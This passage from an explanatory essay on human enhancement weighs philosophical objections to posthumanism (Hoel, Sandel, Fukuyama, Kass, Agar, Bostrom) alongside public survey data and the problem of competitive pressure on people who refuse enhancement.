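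Simon's original reason for satisficing, that nobody can rank all the options, also holds despite the objection. But it doesn't justify choosing an option that is plainly worse and no easier to achieve.

Bradley's objection therefore counts more against banning enhancement than against refusing it. If human life is already good enough, individuals may have no duty to take risks to improve it. But that alone is no reason to stop volunteers from having even better lives without harming anyone else. To justify a ban, opponents need to show that enhancement would harm others or destroy something worth keeping.

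### Remaining human as part of the target

Hoel thinks changing human beings would destroy something worth keeping. He treats being human as valuable in itself, apart from happiness. His example is *Brave New World*, whose characters are happy because they take drugs, but lack human relationships and human ways of living. He judges a future by whether its people could still appreciate Shakespeare and recognise aspects of their own lives in his plays.

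This test allows a lot of change. Hoel says people could eliminate disease or even death and still pass it, since many of the characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. By his standard, the first three targets could be compatible with remaining human. He rejects group minds, unconscious machines, and designer people whose parents chose intelligence and competitiveness over kindness. He also accepts that a human future might contain racism, religious war and another holocaust. Anyone who wants a guarantee of decent lives might find that risk unacceptable.

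His argument also contains a tension. He says we can't apply our ethics to beings very unlike us, just as we can't judge lions by human standards, but he calls a future populated by them a horror. If our standards don't apply, he can't use them to condemn that future. He could more consistently say that he is horrified by the loss of human life as we know it, whatever replaces it.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel gives a different reason in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007). He thinks people should see their talents, and their children, partly as gifts. Parents who choose a child's traits might become less willing to accept the child they get. Successful people might also feel less obliged to help others if they saw talent as something they had paid for rather than as luck. These worries are about attitudes, and ambitious parents can already have the wrong attitudes without using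 genetic technology. Sandel accepts this and criticises those parents too.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama argues for a ban by appealing to Factor X, his name for the shared human nature that he thinks gives everyone equal dignity. It includes reason, language and emotion, but he doesn't think we can reduce it to any one of them, so altering one part might damage the whole. His critics reply that human traits already vary enormously. If dignity depended on having a typical set of them, people with severe mental disabilities would have less of it, which Fukuyama doesn't want to say.

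Leon Kass, a bioethicist who shares many of these fears, thinks dignity comes from human limits. According to The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, he is defending the value of striving, which would mean less if technology gave people a good life without effort. This is a reason to keep some things difficult, but it doesn't show that today's difficulties are the right ones. For example, few of us would keep cancer because fighting it takes courage.

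In 2006, Bostrom and Ord proposed the *reversal test* for examining such judgements. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence and also bad to lower it, she has to explain why the present level happens to be about right. Hoel could answer that he values continuity with the people of the past, so a large change in either direction would be a loss. That answer is coherent, but it gives him little reason to object to small changes.

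Nicholas Agar defends a position of this kind. According to Blackford, he accepts *moderate* enhancement, which improves people to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects *radical* enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. Genes that made someone as good as today's best athletes would be moderate. An intellect far greater than Einstein's would be radical, as would a life much longer than that of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. Moderate enhancement could help with the first two targets, but it couldn't free people from ageing.

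### Judging with values that enhancement would change

Agar thinks that if we fully understood radical enhancement, we would prefer to stay much as we are. Bostrom thinks full understanding would lead us to the opposite preference. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On that theory, some posthuman ways of life could already be valuable to us, even though we can't yet appreciate them, and pursuing them wouldn't mean abandoning our values.

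Nobody has lived both an unenhanced and a posthuman life, so we can't settle this question by asking people who have tried both. Even if such people existed, their answers would be hard to interpret. Blackford argues that radical enhancement would change the values people later use to judge it. Suppose an unenhanced woman rates her present life at 70 and a posthuman life at 40, but after the change rates the posthuman life at 95 and her old one at 20. Whether she chose well would depend on whether we judge by her old values or her new ones.

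Her delight and her earlier reluctance are both weak evidence about whether she chose well. A treatment could make people delighted with almost anything, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be content with mediocre circumstances. As for her reluctance, someone who has only ever been human will tend to value what humans can enjoy.

Vaccari (2019) argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that posthuman life is better, and that Bostrom's case for this fails. Bostrom presents the value of posthuman life as a serious possibility worth exploring. That could justify a careful experiment, but it is a poor reason to make everyone take part.

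Blackford thinks we probably have to decide by the values we have now. Those values include some willingness to change. People go to university or have children knowing that they may come to care about different things, and this seldom makes the decision impossible. Radical enhancement would be a much larger and less familiar change, so he recommends small steps. But each generation might approve of one more step until their descendants held values that the first generation would have found appalling. Small steps give people more chances to stop, but this helps only if they want to.

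### What people say they want

The public is divided, and the answers depend heavily on the purpose of the technology. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults in November 2021 for a report it published in 2022:

| Widespread use of | Good idea for society | Bad idea | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease | 30% | 30% | 39% |
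| Brain implants to process information faster and more accurately | 13% | 56% | 31% |

Forty-eight per cent would probably or definitely want the gene editing for their own baby, while only 20 per cent would want the implant for themselves. So some people want a technology for their family without being convinced it would be good for society.

More recent surveys have asked about embryo selection. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked 6,823 Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and could use a safe, free service to improve their child's chance of attending a top-100 college. About 38 per cent said they would be more likely than not to use embryo screening, compared with 28 per cent for gene editing and 68 per cent for a course to prepare for the admissions test. In a 2024 study by Furrer and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, about three-quarters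 of more than 1,400 American adults approved of screening embryos for physical disease, but just over a third approved of screening for behavioural traits.

Attitudes also vary between countries. In a survey of 20 countries that Pew reported in 2020, a median of 14 per cent of people approved of gene editing to make a baby more intelligent, but in India 64 per cent did.

These figures are evidence against both the idea that nearly everyone wants humanity to stay as it is and the idea that people are eager for radical change. But they are a poor guide to what people will do, because most respondents have never faced the choices they were asked about. IVF was unpopular at first, but The American Scholar reports that some eight million people have since been born through it. Enhancement might also become acceptable as people grow familiar with it, though people who support treating infertility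 may not support making children more intelligent.

### Permitting without requiring

If these differences last, a future acceptable to most people may have to permit enhancement without requiring it. Bostrom's ideal of individual choice fits this. He also thinks everyone should have the chance to become posthuman, which would stop enhancement from becoming a privilege of the rich. As early as 1929, according to Blackford, the scientist J. D. Bernal suggested that humanity might split, with one section developing a balanced human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it".

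The right to refuse may be worth little, however, if refusing costs people their livelihood. Suppose that 100 equally able people apply for ten jobs, and a drug gives anyone who takes it a decisive advantage:

| Who takes the drug | Chance of a job for those who take it | For those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10% |
| 50 people | 20% | 0% |
| Everybody | 10% | – |

Once half the applicants for a job take an enhancement drug, the others have to take it too or give up hope of getting the job. When everybody takes it, they all have the same chance as before, but all bear the cost and side effects. No law has forced them, but few would describe their choice as free. The public seems to expect this kind of pressure. In Pew's 2022 report, 60 per cent of Americans said people would feel pressure to get a brain implant if such implants became widespread.

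The example assumes that the drug gives only a *positional* advantage, meaning that it benefits users only by putting them ahead of others. Bostrom (2003), in *Human genetic enhancements*, recommends discouraging such enhancements and promoting those that benefit their users directly or help other people. Immunity to a disease is useful even if everyone has it, and it also protects other people. Intelligence is harder to classify. A cleverer surgeon takes a job from a rival but also saves more patients, so banning her enhancement would protect the rival's job but mean that fewer patients are saved.

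Governments could reduce the pressure in other ways. They could forbid employers to ask about enhancement, reserve some competitions for unenhanced people, as sports bodies try to do by banning drugs, or guarantee everyone a decent income. An income guarantee would be the most useful, because people who refused enhancement would have enough to live on even if they lost out to enhanced competitors. They would still have less influence if enhanced people held most of the important positions, and they would depend on those people to keep funding the guarantee.

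The Amish offer some precedent for living well outside the race. They refuse many modern technologies, and about 400,000 of them now live in North America, with land, strong communities and large families. They also live under a government that protects their property and has made exceptions for them on matters such as schooling. Unenhanced people might need similar protection from a far more powerful majority. Whether they would get it depends on the relations between humans and posthumans, which Agar and others worry about.

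Children complicate the arrangement further, since someone has to choose for them. In his 2005 paper on posthuman dignity, Bostrom says transhumanists would normally give parents the right to choose enhancements for their future children. A child could later resent having been altered, or having been left to age when her friends were not. Treatments that people can take as adults would avoid this problem, but genetic changes before birth have to be made without the child's consent.

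Letting each person choose also can't satisfy people whose goal involves everyone. Someone who only wants to live and die as an ordinary human being can accept a neighbour who chooses otherwise. But Hoel wants humanity as a whole to remain human, and Fukuyama fears losing an equality that everyone shares, so for them other people's choices are part of the problem. Pearce objects for the opposite reason. Parents who refused the genetic changes he proposes would go on having children who suffered, and he thinks any being's suffering should have the same urgency as our own.
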